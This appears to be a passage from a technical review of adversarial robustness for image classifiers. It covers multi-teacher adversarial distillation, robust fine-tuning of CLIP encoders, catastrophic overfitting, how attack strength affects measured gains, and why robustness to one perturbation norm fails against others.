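If the clean loss has fallen to 10% of its starting value and the robust loss to 40%, the fraction is 0.8. A weight of 0.5 then rises to 0.5075 after one update and approaches 0.8 if the imbalance lasts.

*Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (Zhao, Wang and Wei, 2023) adds a second kind of balancing in a method called B-MTARD. At each step, B-MTARD compares the entropy of the two teachers' predictions. It raises the more confident teacher's temperature by 0.001 and lowers the other's by the same amount, keeping both between 1 and 10. The student's temperature stays at 1.

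B-MTARD describes its balancing step as equalizing the teachers' "knowledge", defined as $\log C-H$, where $C$ is the number of classes and $H$ the entropy. This quantity measures confidence, so a network that was certain but wrong would get the highest score. On CIFAR-10, the clean teacher starts at 2.25 out of a possible 2.30, so its labels are practically one-hot. Balancing lowers its score to 1.25, close to the robust teacher's 1.32, which in effect replaces the clean teacher's hard labels with soft ones.

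The ablation supports this reading. It uses a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and reports the average of clean and robust accuracy.

| Method | Average with PGD-20 | Average with C&W |
|---|---|---|
| RSLAD, robust teacher only | 68.97% | 68.33% |
| Two teachers, fixed equal weights | 68.18% | 67.50% |
| Loss balancing only (MTARD) | 69.05% | 68.10% |
| Temperature balancing only | 69.61% | 68.89% |
| Both (B-MTARD) | 69.94% | 69.04% |

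Without balancing, two teachers do worse than one. Softening the clean teacher's labels accounts for most of the improvement from balancing, and adjusting the loss weights adds only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Replacing the ResNet-56 clean teacher with a larger WideResNet-34-10 lowered the average of clean and PGD-20 accuracy from 69.94% to 69.09%.

The average doesn't show what happens to robustness, so the next table lists clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy, with RSLAD as the single-teacher baseline.

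| Dataset and student | RSLAD | MTARD | B-MTARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.99% / 50.98% | 87.36% / 46.18% | 88.20% / 47.44% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 83.20% / 50.23% | 89.26% / 41.02% | 89.09% / 44.58% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 58.25% / 26.50% | 64.30% / 21.31% | 65.08% / 23.98% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 59.01% / 26.33% | 67.01% / 21.61% | 66.13% / 24.01% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 variant | 48.78% / 17.11% | 52.98% / 16.84% | 56.81% / 17.71% |
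| Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 45.69% / 17.09% | 50.50% / 15.06% | 52.98% / 15.68% |

B-MTARD raises clean accuracy by 4 to 8 points in all six rows but lowers robust accuracy by 1.4 to 5.7 points in five of them. The exception is the ResNet-18 variant on Tiny-ImageNet, where ARD is still more robust, at 19.91%.

Zhao and colleagues call B-MTARD the best method because they rank by the average of clean and robust accuracy. By that measure, an undefended ResNet-18 with no robustness scores 47.29% on CIFAR-10. B-MTARD also leads RSLAD by only 0.33 points for ResNet-18 and 0.12 for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. On that dataset, adding the second teacher mostly trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy at nearly one for one.

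B-MTARD is more accurate and more robust than plain PGD-AT in all four CIFAR settings, but PGD-AT is more robust on Tiny-ImageNet. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) pairs a clean teacher with a robust one in the same way and, in one version, also matches the student's intermediate features to the robust teacher's.

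### Teachers between clean and fully robust

A single teacher can also be trained with an attack of intermediate strength. Maroto and colleagues varied the attack used to train a ResNet-18 teacher, but always trained the ResNet-18 student with AKD at 8/255.

| Teacher's training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher (PGD-AT student) | 84.22% | 46.99% | 56.91% | 19.67% |
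| Clean images | 86.28% | 44.63% | 61.90% | 21.23% |
| Attacks at 2/255 | 86.59% | 45.42% | 62.09% | 22.12% |
| One-step attacks at 8/255 | 83.80% | 47.05% | 58.38% | 23.44% |
| PGD-7 at 8/255 | 82.70% | 47.66% | 56.87% | 24.61% |
| Attacks at 16/255 | 82.15% | 47.25% | – | – |

The teacher trained at 2/255 is a better choice than the clean one, with slightly higher clean and robust accuracy on both datasets. A little adversarial training doesn't seem to remove anything from the teacher that the student needs. The teacher trained at 8/255 gives the most robust student but no gain in clean accuracy, and at 16/255 both measures fall.

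The conflict is much milder on CIFAR-100, where a clean teacher raised clean accuracy by five points without a clear loss of robustness. Maroto and colleagues attribute the better results to CIFAR-100's many similar classes. The robustness gain in the table is uncertain, because they also report 62.09% clean and 19.56% robust accuracy for a clean teacher on this dataset, probably with different settings.

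Several teachers together do better than one. AKD can average the outputs of four networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy.

| Teachers' training | CIFAR-10, one | CIFAR-10, four | CIFAR-100, one | CIFAR-100, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.28% / 44.63% | 87.27% / 43.36% | 62.09% / 19.56% | 63.72% / 20.85% |
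| One-step attacks | 83.80% / 47.05% | 84.05% / 47.51% | 58.38% / 23.44% | 58.79% / 24.64% |
| PGD-7 | 82.70% / 47.66% | 82.96% / 47.96% | 56.87% / 24.61% | 58.34% / 24.93% |

The ensemble improved both clean accuracy and robustness in five of the six cases. In the sixth, with clean teachers on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by a point but lowered robustness by 1.3 points. Maroto and colleagues estimate that training with one-step attacks takes twice as much compute as ordinary training and PGD-7 takes eight times as much, so four one-step teachers take about as much compute as one PGD-7 teacher. For the same compute, the ensemble gives 1.4 to 1.9 points more clean accuracy and practically the same robustness. Mixing clean and robust teachers in one ensemble moved the student smoothly between the results of all-clean and all-robust ensembles.

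Stopping the teacher's training early has a similar trade-off. The student became most robust at a particular stopping point, but early-stopped teachers lowered its clean accuracy. Maroto and colleagues suggest that a teacher stopped early is less confident and has memorized less. The benefit disappeared when they trained a WideResNet-28 with generated images and strong augmentation, which delay memorization. In that setting, the student reached 60.55% AutoAttack accuracy with a fully trained teacher and 59.97% with an early-stopped one.

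In the same setting, a robust teacher raised accuracy on both clean and attacked images without a clean teacher. The WideResNet-28 teacher scored 87.78% on clean images and 58.18% under AutoAttack. A student of the same architecture scored 88.40% and 61.23% when the true labels made up a fifth of its training target.

### What clean accuracy costs in robustness

The size of the trade-off depends on the baseline and the dataset. The table gives the change in clean accuracy, followed by the change in AutoAttack accuracy, both in percentage points.

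| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT to AKD with a clean teacher | +2.1 / −2.4 | +5.2 / −0.1 |
| PGD-AT to AKD with a 2/255 teacher | +2.4 / −1.6 | +5.2 / +2.5 |
| TRADES ($\lambda=6$) to LBGAT | +3.3 / +0.2 | +13.5 / +0.2 |
| TRADES to B-MTARD, ResNet-18 | +5.2 / −1.6 | +7.3 / +0.7 |
| RSLAD to B-MTARD, ResNet-18 | +4.2 / −3.5 | +6.8 / −2.5 |

Clean accuracy rises in every row. On CIFAR-10, robustness falls in every row except LBGAT's. On CIFAR-100, robustness barely changes or rises unless the baseline already has a robust teacher. The comparison with RSLAD isolates the effect of the clean teacher, which interferes with robustness on both datasets.

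LBGAT may avoid the trade-off because its teacher adapts, but its student is also a WideResNet-34-10, which has more capacity to learn both tasks than the students in the other rows. The MobileNetV2 results are consistent with an effect of capacity, since that student lost 5.7 points of robustness on CIFAR-10, while the ResNet-18 lost 3.5. None of these comparisons uses the same student and attack settings for LBGAT and B-MTARD, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

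### CLIP as its own clean teacher

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and captions into vectors (embeddings) in a shared space. To classify an image, it compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "A photo of a cat" and picks the class whose phrase has the highest cosine similarity. This works even for classes it was never specifically trained to recognize, which is called zero-shot classification. Adversarial fine-tuning on one dataset can make the image encoder robust, but it damages this zero-shot ability.

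Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, use the original encoder as the teacher. Their method, FARE, starts the student $\phi$ as a copy of the original encoder $\phi_0$ and minimizes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

This is close to BGAT, but it uses embeddings instead of logits and no labels, even in the attack. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if two image embeddings are close, their cosine similarities to any text embedding are also close. So if the loss is small enough, the student classifies both clean and perturbed images the way the original encoder classifies the clean ones.

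One experiment compared FARE with TeCoA, which fine-tunes on ImageNet's labels. Both methods trained a large CLIP encoder for two epochs on ImageNet, with perturbations of up to either 2/255 or 4/255. The evaluation used two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

| Encoder and training limit | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, 2/255 | 13 other datasets, 4/255 |
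|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

On the 13 datasets not used for training, FARE keeps about seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA, but its robustness results are mixed. The version trained at 2/255 is 6.5 points less robust than TeCoA at the larger test limit, so it trades robustness for clean accuracy there. The version trained at 4/255 is 3.6 points more robust at the smaller limit and 0.5 points more robust at the larger one. Nearly all of the 0.5-point gain comes from PCAM, a two-class medical dataset on which even the original CLIP scores only 52%, so the two methods are effectively tied at the larger limit.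 On ImageNet, TeCoA's labels give it a clear advantage in both clean accuracy and robustness.

FARE also doesn't preserve everything. Accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, fell from 62.6% to 25.4% with the 2/255 version and 18.3% with the 4/255 version. FARE's loss contains no separate term for clean images, which suggests an obvious repair. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that clean accuracy dropped sharply and became unstable early in FARE training, especially at limits of 8/255 and 10/255. They therefore require the student to stay near the original encoder on clean images too:

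$$\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\le\rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

A small auxiliary network sets the strength of this constraint for each image and increases it when the student drifts too far. At similar clean accuracy, LORE had higher robust accuracy than FARE with a simple penalty on clean drift. A larger $\rho$ still makes the encoder more robust but less accurate on clean images. The guarantee is loose because it only limits the change in cosine similarity to $2\sqrt\rho$, or 0.63 at $\rho=0.1$, which is more than enough to change a classification.

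More recent methods report further gains, mostly at smaller perturbation limits. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports a mean robustness gain of 6.4% over FARE under 20-step PGD at 1/255, a much easier test than the CIFAR standard of 8/255. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) changes the training attack by using richer text descriptions of each class, and reports a better trade-off.

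It is still unclear which of the original encoder's outputs the student should match. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP on image-caption pairs from the web and finds that keeping the embeddings close to the original ones markedly improves clean accuracy. But in tests of PMG-AFT, an earlier method, matching logits improved both clean and robust accuracy, while matching features improved neither. The newer method matches both embeddings and logits. The paper suggests that attacks on noisy web images distort the embeddings more, which makes it more important to anchor the student to the original encoder.

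## Whether the gains hold under stronger attacks of the same size

The measured gains from distillation usually shrink when an attacker searches more effectively for a damaging change within the same limit of 8/255 per pixel value. The gains remain almost intact with an LTD teacher, but with an overconfident teacher they can nearly vanish or turn into losses. FGSM is the least reliable test, and it can be especially misleading for networks trained only on FGSM examples.

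### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples alone. It classified 85.18% of clean images correctly, but none under PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts. Mądry and colleagues had already seen this failure, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. It happens suddenly. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), a ResNet-18 variant fails this way around epoch 13 of FGSM training. Its accuracy under FGSM rises sharply on both training and test images, while that under ten-step PGD falls sharply.

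Unlike in robust overfitting, the network also does well on new images as long as the attack is FGSM, so it has overfitted to the attack rather than to its training images. Wong and colleagues traced the problem to where the training attack starts and how far it steps.

| Training attack at 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
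| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Both attacks that led to a collapse change every pixel value by the maximum, 8/255. FGSM does this because it takes one step of that size from the clean image. A step of 16/255 does it from any starting point, because the attack clips every value back to the limit. With a random start and a step of 8/255, about half the values end up short of the limit, and with a step of 10/255 about three eighths do. The network therefore trains on smaller changes too, and no longer overfits to what Wong and colleagues call a restricted threat model.

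"Fast Is Better than Free" concludes that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. Its FGSM network matches the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD training. However, the paper's own PGD-7 network, trained with the same speed-ups, was 4.6 points more robust than the FGSM network, though it took 69 minutes to train instead of 12.

A random start may only postpone the collapse. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), plain FGSM training collapsed around epoch 30, and FAST-FGSM, apparently the random-start method, collapsed around epoch 180. At both points, the gap between the network's logits on FGSM examples and on PGD-7 examples suddenly widened, so monitoring that gap during training is a useful way to detect collapse.

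Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, attribute the collapse to very small gradients. FGSM changes a pixel by the same amount whether it affects the loss a lot or hardly at all. They set the small gradients to zero before taking the sign, so the attack step doesn't change those pixels, and report competitive robustness on several datasets. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* also finds a collapse when the training attack is a one-step version of DeepFool, so the problem isn't limited to FGSM.

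The distilled students discussed below were trained on ten-step attacks, so they shouldn't collapse in this way. But their FGSM scores are just as suspect, because FGSM accuracy can rise while robustness falls.

### Distilled students, attack by attack

Lee and Chung tested their students with FGSM, PGD-20, C&W and AutoAttack, all at 8/255. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between a distilled student and a network of the same architecture trained without a teacher. The students are ResNet-18s, or a close variant for Tiny-ImageNet.

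| Dataset and teacher | Comparison | FGSM | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 73.71% teacher | ARD against PGD-AT | +4.47 | +2.14 | +1.15 | +0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 73.71% teacher | ARD against TRADES | −0.57 | −4.33 | −4.64 | −4.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 63.38% teacher | AdaAD with IGDM against TRADES | +1.00 | −0.23 | −1.10 | −1.70 |
| CIFAR-100, 42.66% teacher | ARD against TRADES | +0.99 | −0.15 | −0.89 | −1.48 |
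| Tiny-ImageNet, 31.30% teacher | ARD against TRADES | +10.55 | +9.47 | +8.06 | +6.57 |
| CIFAR-10, 57.71% LTD teacher | ARD against TRADES | +3.93 | +3.32 | +2.64 | +2.32 |
| CIFAR-10, 57.71% LTD teacher | RSLAD against TRADES | +3.23 | +5.87 | +3.88 | +4.12 |

In the first row, about four fifths of ARD's gain over PGD-AT disappears when the attack changes from FGSM to AutoAttack. The distilled student loses 14.9 points of accuracy, and the PGD-AT network loses 11.3. So most of ARD's apparent advantage comes from images with adversarial examples that FGSM fails to find. FGSM takes a single step, which works well only if the loss is nearly linear over the whole 8/255, and the student's loss may be more curved than the PGD-AT network's.

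ARD's remaining gain of 0.81 points is small but probably real. Its AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.53 points over three runs, so this result alone would leave some doubt. But IAD and AKD gained 0.95 and 0.94 points with the same teacher, and their standard deviations were at most 0.15.

On CIFAR-100, the attack decides the verdict. ARD beats TRADES by a point under FGSM and loses by a point and a half under AutoAttack, and both differences are several times larger than the variation between runs. Somebody who tested only with FGSM would report that distillation stacks with adversarial training, when it does worse than adversarial training with TRADES. The same reversal occurs on CIFAR-10 with the 63.38% teacher. (Overconfident labels explain why these teachers do badly, but not why FGSM fails to notice.)

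The Tiny-ImageNet gain shrinks by more than a third under stronger attacks, but 6.6 points remain, so a gain can shrink without being entirely an artefact.

RSLAD with the LTD teacher shows no downward trend as the attacks get stronger. Its gain over TRADES stays between 3.2 and 5.9 points and is smallest under FGSM. Real added robustness should produce this pattern, at least on these four attacks. The comparison is slightly indirect, since Lee and Chung list TRADES with their other CIFAR-10 results and give no standard deviations for the LTD students. Still, the four-point gain under AutoAttack is far larger than the usual variation between their runs.

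The choice of attack also changes which distillation method looks best. With the same LTD teacher, ARD beats RSLAD by 0.7 points under FGSM but loses by 1.8 points under AutoAttack.

A weak attack can hide a real gain as well as show a false one. With the 63.38% teacher and weight averaging, RSLAD and SAAD scored nearly the same under FGSM (59.96% and 59.74%), but SAAD led under AutoAttack, 50.35% to 46.60%. FGSM would be just as poor a guide for tuning. When Lee and Chung raised the weight of clean distillation in SAAD-C from 0 to 0.25, accuracy fell by 0.3 points under FGSM but by 3.3 points under AutoAttack.

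### Why PGD flatters students of soft labels

Some of the shrinkage happens between PGD-20 and C&W, which differ mainly in the loss they optimize. The next table shows PGD-20 accuracy minus C&W accuracy in Lee and Chung's results. A positive number means C&W was the stronger attack. The CIFAR-10 students were distilled from the 73.71% teacher.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
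| PGD-AT | 0.05 | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| TRADES | 0.73 | 2.01 | 3.12 |
| ARD | 1.04 | 2.75 | 4.53 |
| RSLAD | 1.10 | 3.36 | 4.83 |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 1.13 | 3.77 | 5.08 |

For PGD-AT, which trains on hard labels, the two attacks are equally strong. For every method with soft targets C&W is stronger, and the difference grows with the number of classes. The formula for the gradient suggests why. Ordinary PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image,

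$$\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}=\sum_{i\neq y}s_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\big),$$

where $s_i$ is the student's probability for class $i$, $z_i$ its logit and $y$ the true class. This direction is a weighted sum over all the wrong classes. The logit loss in C&W uses only the strongest wrong class $r$, so its gradient is $\nabla_x z_r-\nabla_x z_y$.

In a made-up example, one student gives an image of a cat probabilities of 0.60 for cat, 0.38 for dog and 0.02 for truck. About 95% of the weight in the sum falls on dog, so both attacks push in nearly the same direction. Another student gives 0.60, 0.22 and 0.18, so dog gets only 55% of the weight. PGD then uses much of the allowed perturbation to make the image look more like a truck, although making it look like a dog would be enough to fool the network. With 100 or 200 classes, the weight can be spread much more thinly.

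Lee and Chung's results with other teachers fit this explanation. C&W was no stronger than PGD-20 against the ARD and RSLAD students of the overconfident 63.38% teacher, but it was stronger by 1.4 points for ARD and 2.7 points for RSLAD when the students learned from the LTD teacher's softer labels.

The gradient is usable, unlike the vanishing gradient in defensive distillation, but following it optimises a goal slightly different from changing the predicted class. The practical result is still similar, because comparing distillation with PGD-AT under ordinary PGD alone favours distillation. On Tiny-ImageNet, ARD's gain over PGD-AT was 15.0 points under PGD-20 and 10.3 under C&W.

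### Attacks that use no gradients

If a network masks its gradients, an attack that doesn't use them should do better than one that does. Chen and Lee describe this result as a standard warning sign. Lee and Chung ran three attacks that don't use the network's gradients on students of the 63.38% teacher. RayS uses only the predicted class and searches for the direction of the nearest decision boundary. Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help the attack. SPSA estimates a gradient from the network's outputs on randomly perturbed copies of the image. RayS and SPSA each had 40,000 queries, and Square Attack had its usual 5,000.

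| Method | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | RayS | Square | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 42.18% | 40.79% | 46.42% | 49.57% | 51.26% |
| RSLAD | 42.03% | 40.57% | 48.21% | 50.89% | 52.93% |
| AdaAD | 44.65% | 43.27% | 48.68% | 52.08% | 53.44% |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 48.58% | 44.76% | 49.67% | 52.01% | 53.83% |
| SAAD | 52.89% | 50.35% | 55.47% | 58.61% | 60.00% |

Every student keeps more accuracy under the black-box attacks than under PGD-20, so none shows the warning sign of gradient masking. Comparing Square Attack with AutoAttack would not reveal masking, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, and accuracy under AutoAttack should therefore be no higher whether or not a network masks its gradients.

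A black-box attack that beats PGD exposes gradient masking, but one that falls short doesn't rule it out, because the attack may just be weak. The student trained using AdaAD with IGDM was only 1.1 points more accurate under RayS than under PGD-20, so a slightly better black-box search might have beaten PGD-20 and indicated masking.

SAAD's lead over ARD is 9.6 points under AutoAttack and between 8.7 and 9.1 under the three black-box attacks, which is strong evidence that the lead doesn't depend on the attack using gradients. Adding IGDM to AdaAD raised accuracy by 4.3 points under FGSM and 1.5 under AutoAttack, but by only 1.0 under RayS and 0.4 under SPSA, and didn't raise it under Square Attack. Some of IGDM's benefit with this teacher may therefore come from making the gradient harder to follow, although the AutoAttack gain suggests that not all of it does.

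Lee and Chung ran no black-box attacks on PGD-AT or TRADES networks, so their results can't show how much distillation adds to adversarial training when the attacker has no access to gradients. The results can still rule out gross gradient masking in the students.

### Why the gains don't add up across attacks

The sum of ARD's gains over PGD-AT under the four attacks, 8.57 points with the 73.71% teacher, is not meaningful because the attacks test the same images at the same perturbation limit. An image that survives all four would count four times. The methods also overlap, since AutoAttack includes refined versions of PGD. Averaging the gains has the same problem, and it gives the three weaker attacks three-quarters of the weight.

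What an evaluator wants is the share of images that survive every attack. If a fraction $R_1$ survives one attack and $R_2$ survives another, the share that survives both satisfies

$$\max(0,\ R_1+R_2-1)\ \le\ R_{\mathrm{both}}\ \le\ \min(R_1,R_2).$$

If two attacks each leave a classifier with 50% accuracy, it could classify anywhere from 0% to 50% of images correctly under both, depending on how many of the same images the attacks fail on. Published tables give only the separate accuracies, so a reader can't work out the combined figure. The lowest separate accuracy is the best available upper limit on it. For this ARD student, that limit is the 41.66% under AutoAttack, and the 56.57% under FGSM doesn't lower it.

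A better attack could lower PGD-AT's 40.85% more than ARD's 41.66%, or the reverse, so the true gain could be larger or smaller than the measured 0.81 points, or even negative. How far it could be from 0.81 depends on how close AutoAttack comes to the best possible attack.

### Attack ensembles and what an adequate test needs

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to estimate whether the gains hold. It uses minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, as Carlini and Wagner's original attacks did. If $d(x)$ is the smallest such change that any attack in an ensemble has found for image $x$, then robust accuracy at a limit $\epsilon$ is the share of images with $d(x)>\epsilon$. One run therefore gives the accuracy at every limit, including 8/255, whereas AutoAttack tests one fixed limit at a time.

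They build each ensemble from nothing by repeatedly adding queries to whichever attack improves the result most per query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network, and the result is how close the ensemble's accuracy curve comes to the lowest curve the full pool of attacks can produce. They selected the ensembles on 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others, with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. The smallest L-infinity ensemble uses 2,400 of its 4,000 queries on a PGD variant with Croce and Hein's logit ratio and 800 on the same variant with cross-entropy.

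At the standard L-infinity limits, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger. With 12,000 queries, the ensemble matched or beat it on five of the 13 held-out networks and was weaker by 0.2 points on average. On all 20 CIFAR-10 networks in the study, the two differed by no more than half a point. AutoAttack's scores are therefore hard to improve on with current gradient attacks. RSLAD's four-point gain with the LTD teacher is unlikely to disappear under a stronger gradient attack, but a gain of 0.8 points is not much larger than the differences between these two attacks.

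The agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods rely heavily on versions of the same self-adjusting PGD and may miss the same weaknesses. Scionis and colleagues also used 1,000 images per network, so a gain of 0.8 points would amount to eight images. Comparing distilled students requires the full 10,000-image test set and several training runs.

Extra queries can only lower a network's score, so a weak attack is sometimes enough to show that one network is less robust than another. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new network if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established network's curve after 12,000. The same reasoning applies to Lee and Chung's results, where the ARD student of the 73.71% teacher scored 44.48% under PGD-20, already below the 46.46% that TRADES kept under AutoAttack. Running AutoAttack on the student could only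 widen the gap. A weak attack can't establish a gain, however, because a student that leads under it may lose that lead under a stronger one.

An adequate test of the claim that distillation stacks with adversarial training would run AutoAttack and a minimum-norm ensemble on both the student and the baseline, and count an image as robust only if it survives both attacks. Publishing the result for each image would let others add new attacks without repeating the old ones. The ensemble can't replace black-box attacks, because Scionis and colleagues' pool contains only white-box gradient attacks, and they warn that it doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients. The baseline therefore needs the black-box attacks too, and a network with an unusual component needs an attack designed around that component.

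## Why robustness to one kind of perturbation fails against others

A network that withstands L-infinity attacks can still fail against other kinds of perturbation. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network on L-infinity adversarial examples. It kept 71.0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks but only 16.4% under L1 attacks. Robustness does sometimes carry over, since another network trained on L1 examples kept 53.4% under L-infinity attacks, which were not part of its training. Adversarial distillation has the same problem because it usually trains the student on the same L-infinity perturbations as ordinary adversarial training. These failures occur mainly because each norm's limit permits changes that the others forbid, and because resisting different kinds of change can require different features.

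### A cube, a ball and an octahedron

A 32 by 32 colour image is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value. The changes an attacker may make fill a shape around that point. An L-infinity limit gives a cube, an L2 limit gives a ball, and an L1 limit gives the counterpart of an octahedron, with a sharp tip along every axis. At the usual limits, the cube's corners extend far beyond the ball, but the ball reaches much further than the cube along each axis.

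How far an attacker can push each value depends on how many values share the budget. This table assumes an even split and adds an L1 limit of 4 for comparison. (The L1 attacker could spend the whole 4 on one value, but no value can change by more than 1.)

| Values changed | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 128 | 0.031 | 0.044 | 0.031 |
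| 254 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 3,072 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

An L2 attack concentrated on fewer than 254 values, about 8% of the image, makes changes that L-infinity training never includes. An L-infinity attack on the whole image moves every value more than three times as far as an L2 attack spread across it can.

Enlarging one shape until it contains the other is rarely practical. A cube that contains the L2 ball needs a limit of 0.5 per value, which would let an attacker turn any image uniform grey. An L2 ball that contains the cube needs a radius of 1.74, the distance from the cube's centre to its corners, which is less extreme but still three and a half times the customary limit.

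A network could still do well in the region its training missed. A linear score $w\cdot x$ shows why it often doesn't. The most that a perturbation $\delta$ can shift the score is

$$\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|\ \text{ for } L_\infty,\qquad \epsilon\,\|w\|_2\ \text{ for } L_2,\qquad \epsilon\max_i|w_i|\ \text{ for } L_1.$$

L-infinity training favours scores that depend on a few inputs, while L1 training favours scores that depend on many. For example, two scores can both have weight vectors of length 1, with one putting a weight of 1 on a single pixel value and the other putting about 0.018 on each of the 3,072 values. The L-infinity attacker can shift the concentrated score by 0.031 and the spread-out score by 1.74. An L1 attacker with a budget of 4 can shift the concentrated score by 1, the full range of a pixel value, and the spread-out score by 0.07. The L2 attacker can shift both by 0.5.

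### A model in which no classifier resists both

Tramèr and Boneh prove that this conflict can be unavoidable. In their model, each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ features:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

The strong feature $x_0$ matches the label with probability $p_0$, which is at least one half. Each weak feature is almost pure noise, but together they predict the label well. For example, with $d=3{,}072$ and $\alpha=3$, $\eta$ is about 0.054. The sum of the weak features averages 166 in the direction of the label with a standard deviation of 55, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

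The L-infinity attacker can change each feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.108 in the example. Shifting every weak feature by that much moves the average of the sum from 166 to −166, so a classifier that relies on the sum is wrong 99.9% of the time. This attack can't reverse $x_0$. An L1 attacker with a limit of 2 can, but it can shift the sum by only 2. Whether a classifier relies on $x_0$ or on the sum, it fails against one of the two attackers.

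The theorem covers every classifier, including ones that combine the features in clever ways. The proof has four steps.

1. Take an example with label $+1$ and let the L-infinity attacker subtract $2\eta$ from every weak feature. The result has the strong feature of a $+1$ example and the weak features of a $-1$ example.
2. Take an example with label $-1$ and let the L1 attacker reverse $x_0$. The result again has the strong feature of a $+1$ example and the weak features of a $-1$ example.
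3. These two kinds of attacked example have exactly the same distribution, so the classifier answers $+1$ equally often on both. That answer is right for the L-infinity attack and wrong for the L1 attack. The same argument works with the labels swapped.
4. Whatever the classifier gains against one attack, it loses against the other:

$$\Pr[f(x+\delta_\infty)=y]+\Pr[f(x+\delta_1)=y]=1.$$

These are only two of the attacks the limits allow, so the average error over the two threat models is at least one half. No classifier can therefore do better than one that always answers $+1$. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs of threat models mutually exclusive perturbations. Their proof extends to other pairs $L_p$ and $L_q$ with $1/p+1/q=1$ and $p<2$, which excludes L2 because $p=2$ gives $q=2$.

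The result depends on the size of the limits. If the L1 limit were below 1, no L1 attack could reverse $x_0$, and a classifier that used only its sign would resist both attacks with accuracy $p_0$. Real images are also much more complex than this model and may contain features that resist both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such simple distributions don't show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suggest current networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that behave like the features in this simple model.

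### What happened on MNIST and CIFAR-10

They then trained a separate network on each kind of perturbation and attacked each network with all of them. The limits on perturbation size for MNIST were 0.3 for L-infinity, 10 for L1 and 2 for L2. For CIFAR-10 they were 4/255 for L-infinity, half the usual value, and about 7.8 for L1. The last column gives union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every type of attack in its row. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images.

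| Dataset and training | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| MNIST, L1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, L2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
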